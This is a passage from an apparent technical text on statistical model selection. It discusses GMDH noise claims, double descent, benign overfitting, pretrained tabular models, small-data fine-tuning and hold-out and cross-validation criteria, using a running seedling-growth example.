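This limit helps in judging a claim from the early 1970s. GMDH researchers reported that, in their best experiments, modelling still worked when the noise was ten times the signal, provided that they used an additional criterion to make the final choice of model.

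If "ten times" means that the noise has ten times the signal's power, one measurement carries at most 0.069 bits about the signal, and 20 measurements carry at most 1.4. If the whole signal comes from one of 20 equally likely terms, identifying that term takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. No method could do this reliably from 20 measurements, and near-certainty would require at least 63.

The running example gives a similar result when the noise has ten times the power of the signal. The noise-free signal has a mean square of 1.32, so the noise variance is 13.2. With 20 points, only the first term is still worth including, and a modeller who knew which term it was could reduce the error in predicting the average outcome by about a quarter. Searching for that term would probably fail, because it lowers the training error by 1.7 on average, while the best of the 16 useless terms lowers it by 3.0.

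With 265 points, the modeller would be in the same position as with 20 points and a noise variance of 1. If "ten times" refers to amplitude instead, the noise has 100 times the signal's power, and even the first term is worth including only with more than 132 points.

The reported success is therefore possible with a long sample, or with outside knowledge that rules out most of the candidate models. GMDH researchers in those years recommended adding prior information to make their models more resistant to noise. The result isn't evidence that an external criterion alone can recover a relationship from a few very noisy points.

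### What a missing term means

A term can have a real effect even when the best predictive model omits it, as the critical variances show. Suppose the nursery gives fertiliser to five of its ten seedlings, spread evenly over the ages, and it makes each treated plant 0.4 cm taller. Fertiliser then contributes 0.04 to the mean square, while σ²/n is 0.1. The nursery would therefore predict heights better by leaving fertiliser out of the model, even though it works on every plant that gets it. With more than 25 seedlings, the fertiliser term would be worth including.

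Reporting the estimate with its uncertainty is more informative here than leaving the term out of the model. If the ten plants happened to show the true difference of 0.4 cm, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.6 cm. The data would be compatible with no effect and with an effect four times the true size.

A term with a large effect can also drop out if another input carries nearly the same information. Suppose light and temperature, again with a correlation of 0.98, both raise the outcome with a coefficient of 1. Adding temperature to a model that already includes light reduces the expected prediction error by only 0.04, while estimating its coefficient from 20 points with σ² = 1 increases that error by 0.05. The model with light alone therefore predicts better, and its coefficient of about 1.98 includes the effect of temperature. A grower who used this model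 to decide whether to heat the greenhouse would wrongly conclude that heating makes no difference.

Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko accept that a modeller who wants to know how an object works needs the physical model, and they propose methods for finding it. One is to vary the noise or the number of data points, track how the criterion's minimum moves, and extrapolate to the true structure. This can help if the important terms appear at noise levels and sample sizes the modeller can reach. With 20 points, however, the modeller can only discard data or add noise, and both make weak terms harder to find. At σ² = 1, the fourth term in the running example isn't worth including until the sample exceeds 100 points, so the modeller would have to infer that it exists from models that all leave it out.

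## Models with more parameters than data points

The nursery's ninth-degree polynomial fitted its data exactly and made absurd predictions. Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training cases, fit those cases exactly and still predict new ones well. So zero training error doesn't prove overfitting, and the number of coefficients can't be a general measure of complexity.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. With no added safeguards against overfitting, the network classified 100 percent of the training pictures and 85.75 percent of the test pictures correctly. When they trained the same network on the same pictures with random labels, it still matched every training label but got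 only 9.78 percent of the test pictures right, about the same as guessing.

The two runs had the same parameter count and the same training error, so neither explains why one predicted well. Their held-out scores differed, as did those of networks trained on the true labels. A plain network with one hidden layer and 1.2 million parameters also fitted the training pictures perfectly, but it classified only 50.51 percent of the test pictures correctly.

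### Double descent in a case we can solve

When a linear model has more coefficients than data points, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent, which trains a model in small steps and is the usual way to train networks, reaches the same solution in a linear model if it starts from zero. This makes the linear case a useful stand-in for larger models.

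Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the method's exact error for p independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1. If the model includes every useful input, the expected squared error in predicting the average outcome of a new case is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p below n − 1

(1 − n/p)‖β‖² + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p above n + 1

and it is infinite in between. Here ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. If the model omits useful inputs, their squared coefficients add to the noise variance.

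The σ² terms come from fitted noise. As p approaches n from below, some combination of the inputs hardly varies within the sample, and estimating its coefficient means dividing noise by a number close to zero. When p exceeds n, each added input gives the model another way to match the outcomes, so it can use smaller coefficients, and the fitted noise affects new predictions less. With n = 20, the σ² term is about 1.1σ² at p = 10, 18σ² at p = 18 and 0.11σ² at p = 200.

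The other term is lost signal. Twenty data points determine the coefficient vector along only 20 directions, and the minimum-norm rule sets its components in all other directions to zero. On average, the fit keeps a fraction n/p of ‖β‖² and loses the rest, which is 90 percent of ‖β‖² at p = 200.

The next table applies the formula to the running example, with normal inputs, σ² = 1 and useless inputs added after the four useful ones.

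| Coefficients, p | Fitted noise | Lost signal | Error on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0 | 2.11 |
| 18 | 18.00 | 0 | 19.00 |
| 22 | 20.00 | 0.12 | 21.12 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 2.71 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 1.19 | 2.30 |
| 2,004 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 2.32 |

The error falls, rises to a peak near p = n and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. In this example, the lowest error in the second descent is 2.30, barely below the 2.32 of a model with no inputs and well above the 1.20 of the two-term model.

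The second descent is more useful when the modeller can't tell which inputs matter. Belkin, Hsu and Xu give an example with 40 data points, 100 inputs and a signal 25 times as strong as the noise. If the inputs enter in random order, the model with all 100 has the lowest error, 0.67, against 1.04 for the best model with fewer than 40. But if the inputs' squared coefficients fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the inputs with the largest coefficients enter first, the formula gives an error of 0.12 with 14 inputs.

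### The same curve in networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the term "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) and reported the pattern in networks, decision trees and boosting. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on 10,000 handwritten digits, using randomly generated features. With 10,000 features the classifier was useless, but with many more it beat the best of the small models.

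Their explanation is that a larger model includes smoother curves through the same points. They illustrated this with two fits to ten points. The norm of the coefficients (the square root of their sum of squares, rescaled for the number of features) was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother. The nursery's polynomial, with ten coefficients for ten plants, is exactly at the peak, where only one curve fits, so there is no smoother one.

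In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of training cases on which a training procedure gets close to zero error. They found that test error peaks when this number is about equal to the actual number of training cases. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a single large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during training.

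Noise in the labels strengthens the effect. With the correct CIFAR-10 labels, Nakkiran and colleagues saw no peak over training time and usually none over model size, though one of their five-layer networks did show one. When they randomised 10 or 20 percent of the labels, both peaks appeared. On CIFAR-100 and on translation tasks, they saw a peak over model size even without added noise, but no second descent over training time. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) likewise found a second descent over training time only when label noise exceeded a threshold.

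Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the double descent peak in test error, and so does a well-chosen penalty on large coefficients in linear regression. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size.

### When a perfect fit does little harm

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when a minimum-norm fit can absorb all the noise in a sample and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the inputs in decreasing order, after a rotation that makes them uncorrelated. For the inputs beyond the first k, define two effective ranks:

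rₖ = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

Both equal the number of remaining inputs if those all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the first k at which rₖ reaches a fixed multiple of n. When k* is small compared with n, the fitted noise adds an error of the order of

σ²(k*/n + n/R), with R evaluated at k*

Overfitting is benign when this is small and the total variance of the inputs is also small compared with n. The data then have a few important directions and far more than n unimportant ones, across which the noise can spread.

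Shrinking each of the 2,000 useless inputs in the table's last row to a variance of 0.001 lowers the minimum-norm fit's error on new outcomes from 2.32 to about 1.2, close to that of the best small model. The fit still has 2,004 coefficients and still passes through all 20 points. A shrunken input needs a coefficient about 32 times larger to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm rule fits most of the pattern with the four useful inputs. The other 2,000 fit the noise but barely affect new predictions. The improvement required more than the sample, because someone had to know which inputs to shrink.

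"Benign" is also a weaker word than it sounds. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that a perfect fit can be nearly as good as the best-tuned model even when the best-tuned model learns nothing. The 200-input row of the table is close to this case. The best penalty on the squared coefficients would lower its error only from 2.30 to about 2.25.

### Counting effective parameters

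Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent comes from plotting error against the wrong quantity. In their decision-tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues increased the parameter count first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once that tree could grow no further, by averaging more trees. Adding leaves makes predictions more sensitive to noise, while averaging makes them less so. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the error peak by changing when they switched from adding leaves to averaging trees.

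A similar switch occurs in linear regression when the number of inputs, p, equals the number of data points, n. Beyond that point, the model still fits only n dimensions, and adding inputs just changes which n dimensions it fits.

Curth and colleagues therefore count effective parameters. Each prediction in these models is a weighted sum of the n training outcomes. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the cases to be predicted. For an ordinary regression with fewer coefficients than data points, this number equals p, the number of coefficients, when computed at the training inputs. For new cases in the table above, it is 360 at p = 18 but about 2.2 at p = 200. When they plotted test error against this number, the second descent became part of the familiar U-shaped curve. They showed this for trees, boosting and linear regression, but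 left open whether it holds for deep networks.

They also suggest using the effective parameter count to choose among models with zero training error, since it requires no held-out outcomes, and they report one encouraging example from boosting. But choosing the lowest count can favor a worse model, because the count measures sensitivity to noise but not lost signal. Of the two fits with 2,004 inputs, the equal-scale fit has about 0.2 effective parameters and an error of 2.32, while the rescaled fit has about 4 and an error of about 1.2.

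### Preferences for simple functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a single explanation for these results. A modeller can keep a very flexible model and add a preference for simple solutions, instead of ruling complex ones out. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias. It can be explicit, as with a penalty that grows with the power of each term in a polynomial, or implicit, as when gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution without a penalty on the norm.

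Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, a 15th-degree one and a 15th-degree one with such a penalty, on three problems and a range of sample sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others throughout. With few points it behaved like the second-degree polynomial, and with many it could use its higher powers. In principle, the nursery could have kept its ninth-degree polynomial by adding such a penalty. The penalty's preference for low powers suits its seedlings because they grow in a straight line, but it would have been less helpful if they grew in spurts.

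There are also mathematical guarantees for models that are simple in this sense. One that Wilson describes holds with probability 1 − δ for every rule h, given weights P(h) that the modeller assigned before seeing the data:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

for error rates between 0 and 1. A rule with a short description can have a large weight, however many parameters it has. For CIFAR-10, a bound of this family guarantees an error rate of at most 16.6 percent for a network with millions of parameters, with at least 95 percent probability.

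With 20 cases, the same formula guarantees very little. Even for a single rule chosen in advance, with P(h) = 1, it guarantees with 95 percent probability only that the true error rate is at most 27 percentage points above the training error rate. For a rule that takes ten bits to describe, that margin grows to 50 points. A good preference among rules can still help when the sample is small, but we can't use the bound to confirm that the preference was good.

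### Pretraining as information from outside the sample

A model can acquire such a preference through pretraining, which means training it first on a large body of other data. TabPFN, a neural network from the company Prior Labs, is pretrained for tables of data. Its developers generate artificial tables from structural causal models, which are random systems of causes and effects, and train the network to predict hidden outcomes in them. A user then gives it the labelled rows of a real table and the new cases, and it predicts the outcomes without changing any of its parameters, so comparing the number of parameters with the number of rows doesn't indicate whether it will overfit.

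*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists limits of 1,000 rows and 100 input columns for the first version of TabPFN, and 10,000 rows and 500 columns for the second, released in 2025. According to the developers' report *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second version was the first pretrained model for tables to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had been the default method for decades.

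The developers report in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that TabPFN's successor beat XGBoost, a popular boosting program, on every classification table in their comparison with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and on 87 percent of larger ones. But XGBoost ran with its default settings, and a win rate doesn't show how large the wins were.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives the margins for TabPFN-3 on medical data.

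| Table | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 ± 0.028 | 0.828 ± 0.022 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 ± 0.029 | 0.885 ± 0.041 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.008 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 ± 0.010 | 0.819 ± 0.005 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.002 |

On the first three tables, which are small, TabPFN-3 beats XGBoost by less than the reported spread of either model's scores. On the two large intensive-care tables, it is behind by much more than the spread. This fits the idea that outside information matters most when there are few rows, but the advantage on any one small table may be slight.

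### Fine-tuning large models on a few examples

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained model on new examples, can work with very few of them. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), researchers invented simple algorithms, such as counting the distinct digits in a number, and gave each a made-up name. They fine-tuned language models on nine Python examples of an algorithm. The more capable models could then write it in other programming languages, while a control model could not. Nine examples can't teach a programming language, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

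The same small dataset can be enough for one use and too little for another. *SemiFA* (2026) used 790 training examples of semiconductor defects. A small classifier with 214,000 parameters, still about 270 per example, reached 92.1 percent accuracy when placed on top of a pretrained image network. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write defect reports reached almost zero training loss within one pass through the data, then produced memorised templates or malformed reports for unseen images. The models differed in task as well as size, and writing a report is harder than choosing a class.

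Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how often to repeat a small dataset. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after about two passes. With more passes, the judged quality of the answers didn't improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Fresh examples lowered the held-out loss.

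Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long worked solutions to reasoning problems. For the same number of training steps, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 passes over 400 examples than after a single pass over 51,200. Held-out loss kept rising with repetition even as accuracy improved.

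In both studies, repetition raised the held-out loss, but the model got better at its task only in the second. The loss can rise while the model improves because it measures how much probability the model gives to the exact words of a reference answer, and a model can solve a problem in other words. Part of the gain came from learning to finish answers. Models trained for one pass completed only 24 percent of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89 percent after 32 passes. Fresh data still helped, since with 16 passes over solutions from a strong model, four times as many examples raised accuracy from 26.1 to 35.5 percent.

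Kopiczko and colleagues propose stopping when the model reproduces its training examples almost perfectly, a criterion that uses only the training data. It worked as a rough guide, but once training accuracy had peaked, it could no longer reveal differences in test accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 100 percent training accuracy both after 32 passes over 1,600 examples and after 128 passes over 400, but its test accuracy was 22.9 percent in the first case and 12.4 percent in the second.

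### Why a held-out check is still needed

Models with more parameters than data points still need a held-out check. The check doesn't involve counting parameters, so it works the same way for 2 coefficients or 7 billion. These models do undermine penalties based on parameter counts.

Internal criteria work poorly for models that fit the training data perfectly. For a linear model that passes through every training point, the optimism is 2σ² however many coefficients it has, so a version of Cp that adds the actual optimism to the training error gives every such model the same score. AIC uses the logarithm of the training error, which is undefined when that error is zero. The shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation divides zero by zero, although one can still refit the model with each case left out in turn.

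Double descent can also make a held-out check choose the wrong model, because modellers often compare models fitted to part of the data and then refit the chosen one to all of it. Suppose we fit two models to 10 of the 20 points in the running example, one with 12 inputs and one with 22, each including the four useful ones. Both fit the 10 points exactly. Their expected errors on new outcomes are 11.2 and 2.6, so the larger model will usually do better on the held-out points. After refitting to all 20 points, the expected errors are 2.7 for the smaller model and 21.1 for the larger. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect, in which extra data push a model of fixed size towards its peak in error. A penalty on large coefficients reduces this risk, as does holding out only a few points at a time.

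For a pretrained model, the held-out cases must also be absent from the pretraining data. This is easy to ensure for TabPFN when it is trained only on artificial tables, but some versions were trained further on real ones. A good score on a public table is weak evidence if the model was trained on that table.

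## The regularity criterion: fit on one part, score on another

In its first years, Ivakhnenko's group used the regularity criterion and no other external criterion. Most people outside GMDH know the same calculation as hold-out validation. It has five steps:

1. Divide the data into A and B.
2. Fit every candidate model on A.
3. Compute each fitted model's squared error on B.
4. Choose the form of model with the lowest score.
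5. Estimate the coefficients of that form again, this time from all the data.

Anything else the modeller learns from the data before scoring, such as a scale for each input, must also come from A alone. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give this as a general rule in *Model validation in machine learning*, because otherwise the held-out cases would influence the models they are used to score.

The nursery can try this on its ten seedlings, with the odd ages in A and the even ages in B.

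| Polynomial | Coefficients | Training error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 38.5 | 39.6 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.30 | 3.36 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 16.5 |

The quartic has the lowest training error because it fits all five plants in A exactly, but its prediction for the ten-week plant in B is off by more than 8 cm. The line has the lowest error on B, so the regularity criterion selects it, though another split could reverse its small lead over the quadratic. The line fitted on A has a slope of 2.18 cm a week. Refitting it to all ten plants gives 2.10, which is closer to the true slope of 2.

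Bulgakova and Zosimov, in *The Problem of Software Implementation Iterative Algorithms of Inductive Modeling*, write the criterion as

‖y_B − X_B θ̂_A‖²

where y_B lists the outcomes in B, X_B holds the values of the model's terms for the same cases, and θ̂_A is the set of coefficients estimated on A. The double bars with the square mean the sum of squares. For the nursery's line this is 5.65, or 1.13 per plant.

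The normalised form divides this by ‖y_B‖², or by the sum of squared deviations of y_B from its mean. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen, but it makes scores comparable across outcomes measured in different units. For the line, the first version gives 0.006 and the second 0.035. The second is more informative, because a model can score well on the first just by getting the general size of the outcomes right.

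### Why the expected score has a minimum

Suppose that every case in A has a partner in B with the same inputs. Scoring on B then means predicting new outcomes at the inputs used for fitting, so the earlier formulas apply with n_A, the number of cases in A, in place of n:

expected score per held-out point = σ² + b² + σ²s/n_A

expected training error on A = σ² + b² − σ²s/n_A

Training error keeps falling as the modeller adds terms. But the last part of the held-out score grows by σ²/n_A with each term, so the score starts to rise once a new term reduces the misfit b² by less than that amount.

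The penalty for complexity is larger when the cases in B have new inputs. For normally distributed inputs, the expected score is (σ² + b²)(1 + s/(n_A − s − 1)), by a result from Belkin, Hsu and Xu. With ten cases in A, fitting two coefficients raises the expected score by 29 percent of σ² + b², compared with 20 percent of σ² in the simpler formula.

### Choosing for a sample half the size

The held-out score measures how well a model predicts after fitting on n_A points, but the nursery, like any user, will apply a model refitted on all n. For the running example, with 10 of its 20 points in each part, the prediction errors after fitting on 10 points and on all 20 are as follows.

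| Coefficients, s | Expected score on B, fitted on 10 | Expected error on new outcomes, refitted on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The score is lowest with two terms because it is based on fits to ten points, while a fit to all 20 does best with three. Including the third term reduces the error by 0.0625, but estimating its coefficient adds 0.10 with ten points and 0.05 with 20.

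The loss here is only about 0.01, but it could reach 0.05 for each wrongly omitted term if the term contributed just under 0.10. The score also overstates the final model's error, averaging 1.27 for a form whose error after refitting is 1.17. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about 50/50 splits in general.

A larger part A reduces both problems. GMDH users often put about two-thirds of the data there, but with 13 of the 20 points, estimating a coefficient still adds 0.077 to the expected error, so the third term looks harmful. Part A would need at least 17 points for the term to look helpful. That leaves three in B, and an average over three points varies a great deal from split to split. According to Anastasakis and Mort, Mehra complained in 1977 that the method had no clear rule for the size of each part, and that dividing a short series could cause problems in itself.

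### Swapping the halves

The symmetric regularity criterion uses each half in both roles:

‖y_B − X_B θ̂_A‖² + ‖y_A − X_A θ̂_B‖²

When the nursery fits on the even ages and scores on the odd ones, the line's error is 1.53 and the quadratic's is 2.18. The average error over both directions is 1.33 for the line and 1.67 for the quadratic, so the line's lead grows from 0.03 to 0.34. Every plant is now scored once, which makes the comparison steadier.

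Each fit still uses only n_A points after swapping, though, so the expected score per point remains σ² + b² + σ²s/n_A. In the running example, this is still lowest with two terms.

Anastasakis and Mort also list a "stability" criterion, which fits a model on A and adds up its squared errors over A and B together. Including A in the score uses more data but removes the protection against complexity. If the halves are equal in size and have similar inputs, the expected score is σ² + b² per point, because fitting lowers the expected error on A by as much as it raises it on B. Adding useless terms then leaves the expected score unchanged, and if A is the larger part, it lowers the expected score.

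### Cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, the modeller divides the sample into k parts, holds out each in turn, fits the model on the rest and averages the squared errors:

CV = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖yⱼ − Xⱼ θ̂₍₋ⱼ₎‖²

Here j runs over the k parts, and θ̂₍₋ⱼ₎ is estimated without part j. With k = 2 this is the symmetric criterion divided by n. With k = n, each part is a single case and the method is leave-one-out. Each fit uses n(1 − 1/k) points, so a larger k brings that number closer to the n points used in the final fit. Yurachkovskiy brought the idea into GMDH in 1977 as the "averaged regularity criterion".

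Using the same formula for the expected score, the running example gives:

| Scheme | Points in each fit | Score with two terms | Score with three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves | 10 | 1.273 | 1.310 |
| Five-fold | 16 | 1.198 | 1.198 |
| Ten-fold | 18 | 1.184 | 1.177 |
| Leave-one-out | 19 | 1.178 | 1.168 |
| Final model's error | 20 | 1.173 | 1.160 |

On average, five-fold cross-validation gives the same score with or without the third term, while ten-fold and leave-one-out give slightly better scores with it. The formula assumes that the held-out cases have the same inputs as the fitted ones, which can't be exactly true when only one case is held out. The leave-one-out scores calculated earlier are slightly higher than the formula's but in the same order.

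These are averages, and a score computed from 20 points varies far more than the differences in the last few rows. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes nearly all of the pessimistic bias that comes from training on fewer points, but Baygin and colleagues warn that its estimates can still be unstable in small samples.

### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Under least squares, Kondo's shortcut gives every leave-one-out error from a single fit:

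yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)

Here ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the prediction for case i from a model fitted without that case. The leverage hᵢ is the weight of case i's own outcome in its fitted value.

Replacing yᵢ with the prediction ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ shows why the shortcut works. The model fitted without case i passes exactly through this new point, so adding the point would not change the fit. Restoring the outcome to yᵢ then moves the fitted value by hᵢ times the change in the outcome, so ŷᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = hᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎). Rearranging gives the shortcut, yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ).

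The nursery's ten-week seedling is 21.4 cm tall. The line fitted to all ten plants predicts 20.69 cm, a residual of 0.71 cm. For a straight line and these ages, the leverage is 1/10 + (age − 5.5)²/82.5, or 0.345 for this plant. The leave-one-out error is therefore 0.71/(1 − 0.345) = 1.08 cm. A line fitted to the other nine plants predicts 20.32 cm, which gives the same error.

The five-week seedling has a leverage of only 0.103, so leaving it out of the fit changes its error much less, from −1.39 to −1.55 cm. Over all ten plants, the mean squared leave-one-out error is 1.13, compared with a training error of 0.75. The true error is 1.14, though the leave-one-out error is this close to it partly by luck.

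### Sarychev's proof

Anastasakis and Mort report that Sarychev gave the regularity criterion a theoretical basis in papers from 1989 and 1990. Sarychev assumed repeated observations, in which the modeller measures the same inputs more than once and can put the repeats in different parts of the data. Under this scheme, the expected value of the criterion has a minimum in both its ordinary and symmetric forms. When the noise variance is small, the minimum is at the true structure, and as the noise grows, it moves to simpler models.

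The formula above shows the same shift. With 10 points in A, each term's critical noise variance is half its value with 20 points. In the running example, the expected score is therefore lowest with all four terms when σ² is below 0.1, and with no terms when σ² is above 10.

Sarychev and Sarycheva (2019), in *GMDH-Based Optimal Set Features Determination in Discriminant Analysis*, describe the general form of such a proof. The steps are to calculate how the expected criterion depends on the structure, prove that a best structure exists, and find the condition under which it is simpler than the true one. They do this for discriminant analysis, which assigns cases to one of two groups, using both an A/B split and leave-one-out. A feature whose average really differs between the groups should be left out of the rule if its contribution is below a threshold. They derive the threshold by neglecting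 terms of order 1/n², and it approaches zero as the sample grows.

These proofs concern the expected criterion, but a modeller has only the criterion from one sample, which may be lowest for a different model. The proofs also show why the minimum becomes hard to find in long samples, since σ²s/n_A shrinks towards zero as n_A grows and the curve becomes almost flat beyond the true structure. Anastasakis and Mort cite a proof that the regularity criterion has no clear minimum with unlimited data, and a recommendation to use it with care on very large samples.

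### Finding the true structure and predicting well

Shao (1993) proved in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* that this flatness prevents leave-one-out from reliably finding the true structure. Even as the sample grows without limit, the probability that it selects the linear model with the best predictive ability doesn't approach 1. When it fails, it usually selects a model that is too large.

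Leave-one-out scoring has trouble when two candidates both contain every real term and one also contains a useless term. The useless term raises the expected score by about σ²/n, but the random part of the difference between the two scores is also of order σ²/n. More data shrinks both at the same rate. *More limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations* (2020) describes the result as a difference in performance that stays similar in magnitude to its uncertainty.

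We can work out how often this leads to a mistake. Let a term lower the training error of the full-sample fit by z²σ²/n, as before. If the modeller fits on n_A points and averages the score over many random splits, adding the term changes the average score by approximately

(σ²/n)(1 + n/n_A − z²)

The term therefore gets in when z² exceeds 1 + n/n_A. For leave-one-out this threshold is about 2, the same as for Cp.

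| Share of the data used in each fit | Threshold for z² | Chance of accepting one useless term |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all (leave-one-out) | 2 | 16% |
| Half | 3 | 8% |
| One-tenth | 11 | 0.1% |

None of these chances depends on n. To make the chance of a mistake vanish, the modeller has to fit on a smaller and smaller share of the data as the sample grows. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, states the condition for a version that leaves out d cases at a time. The method is consistent, meaning that it finds the best model with a probability approaching 1, if d/n tends to 1 while the number of fitted cases, n − d, grows without limit.

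This is the opposite of the advice for prediction, where a larger part A kept a useful third term in the running example. The advice differs because the harm a mistake does depends on the goal. Suppose there are 1,000 points and σ² = 1. A useless term adds 0.001 to the prediction error, so leave-one-out does little harm by including one. With 100 points in each fit, the modeller would rarely include a useless term but would usually miss a real one that contributes 0.005. Missing it raises the prediction error by a net 0.004, four times the increase from a useless term. A scientist asking which causes are real might still prefer the stricter method.

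According to Shao's later theory, leave-one-out, like AIC and Cp, tends to add useless terms in large samples when several candidates of fixed size are correct. If no candidate is correct, as when the truth is a smooth curve and the candidates are polynomials, the models these methods choose predict about as well as the best candidate. In that case, methods with heavier penalties can choose a model that is too small.

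Rivals and Personnaz (1999), in *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, found that cross-validation performed very poorly at selecting linear models compared with classical statistical tests, and recommended the tests. A test at the 5 percent level requires z² above 3.84, so it keeps fewer useless terms than leave-one-out does. But with σ² known, it would keep the useful third term of the running example in only 20 percent of samples, compared with 39 percent at a threshold of 2. The case for tests is therefore stronger when the aim is to identify the true terms.

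Shao's condition also doesn't apply to every comparison. According to *Consistency of Cross Validation* (2008), A and B can be of similar size when at least one of the competing methods is nonparametric (it doesn't assume a fixed set of coefficients) and learns at the slower rate typical of such methods. The difference between the methods' errors then shrinks more slowly than σ²/n and can be detected from the held-out score.

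### The selection step in GMDH algorithms

Both main types of GMDH algorithm fit coefficients by least squares on A and use the regularity criterion on B only to rank the fitted models. They differ in what they use the ranking for.

The combinatorial algorithm fits every possible combination of terms on A. It scores them all on B, finds the best model of each size, and selects the size with the lowest score. The criterion doesn't affect which models the algorithm considers. Training error could also rank models of the same size, because it is equally optimistic for each of them. The held-out score is needed to compare models of different sizes.

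The number of models becomes a problem as terms are added. Three terms give seven combinations, while 20 give 1,048,575. When that many models are scored on the same part B, much of the best model's score may be due to luck. Anastasakis and Mort report that early programs could handle 18 terms and later ones 23 to 25.

Bulgakova and Zosimov describe a program that represents each model as a string of zeros and ones, so that 101 means the first and third terms without the second. The least-squares equations for any model use sums of products of its terms, and many models share the same sums. To save time, the program calculates the full table of sums once and picks out the rows and columns for the terms in each string.

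The multilayered algorithm applies the criterion at every layer. Only the outputs of the polynomials that score best on B go to the next layer, so the ranking limits which models later layers can build. If an input is useful only in combination with two others, every pair containing it may score badly in the first layer, and the basic algorithm then cannot reintroduce it.

Ivakhnenko's answer was to keep more polynomials in each layer. Anastasakis and Mort quote the claim that the best model will never be lost if each layer keeps enough of them, but they add that this makes the model more complex and increases computing time. Bulgakova and Zosimov instead use a generalised algorithm in which every layer can use the original inputs again. It also searches all combinations of terms within each small polynomial, so that it can leave out terms that don't help.

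From the second layer on, the score is no longer a clean held-out error. All the coefficients still come from A, but the program has already used B to choose the inputs. Even so, the program also uses the lowest score in each layer to determine when to stop adding layers.

Refitting is also more complicated than in the combinatorial algorithm, because the final model is a chain of polynomials, each fitted separately. In 1975, Duffy and Franklin proposed re-estimating all the terms of the final equation from both parts of the data. According to Anastasakis and Mort, Molnar made a similar proposal in 1987, arguing that fitting the polynomials one at a time loses information about the correlations between them. Molnar's version then used Akaike's criterion to remove unnecessary coefficients, which added an internal criterion after the external one.

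## The unbiasedness criterion: fit two halves and compare the models

To apply the unbiasedness criterion, we fit a model of the same form to each half of the data and compare the two models' predictions with each other, rather than with held-out outcomes as in the regularity criterion. If seedlings really grow 2 cm a week, that pattern should appear in both halves of the nursery's sample. The noise differs between the halves, so models that fit the noise should make different predictions.

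The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the data into A and B, usually of equal size.
2. Fit each form of model twice, once on A and once on B.
3. Predict every case in the whole sample with both fitted models.
4. Add up the squared differences between the two sets of predictions, and choose the form with the lowest sum.

Bulgakova and Zosimov write the criterion as

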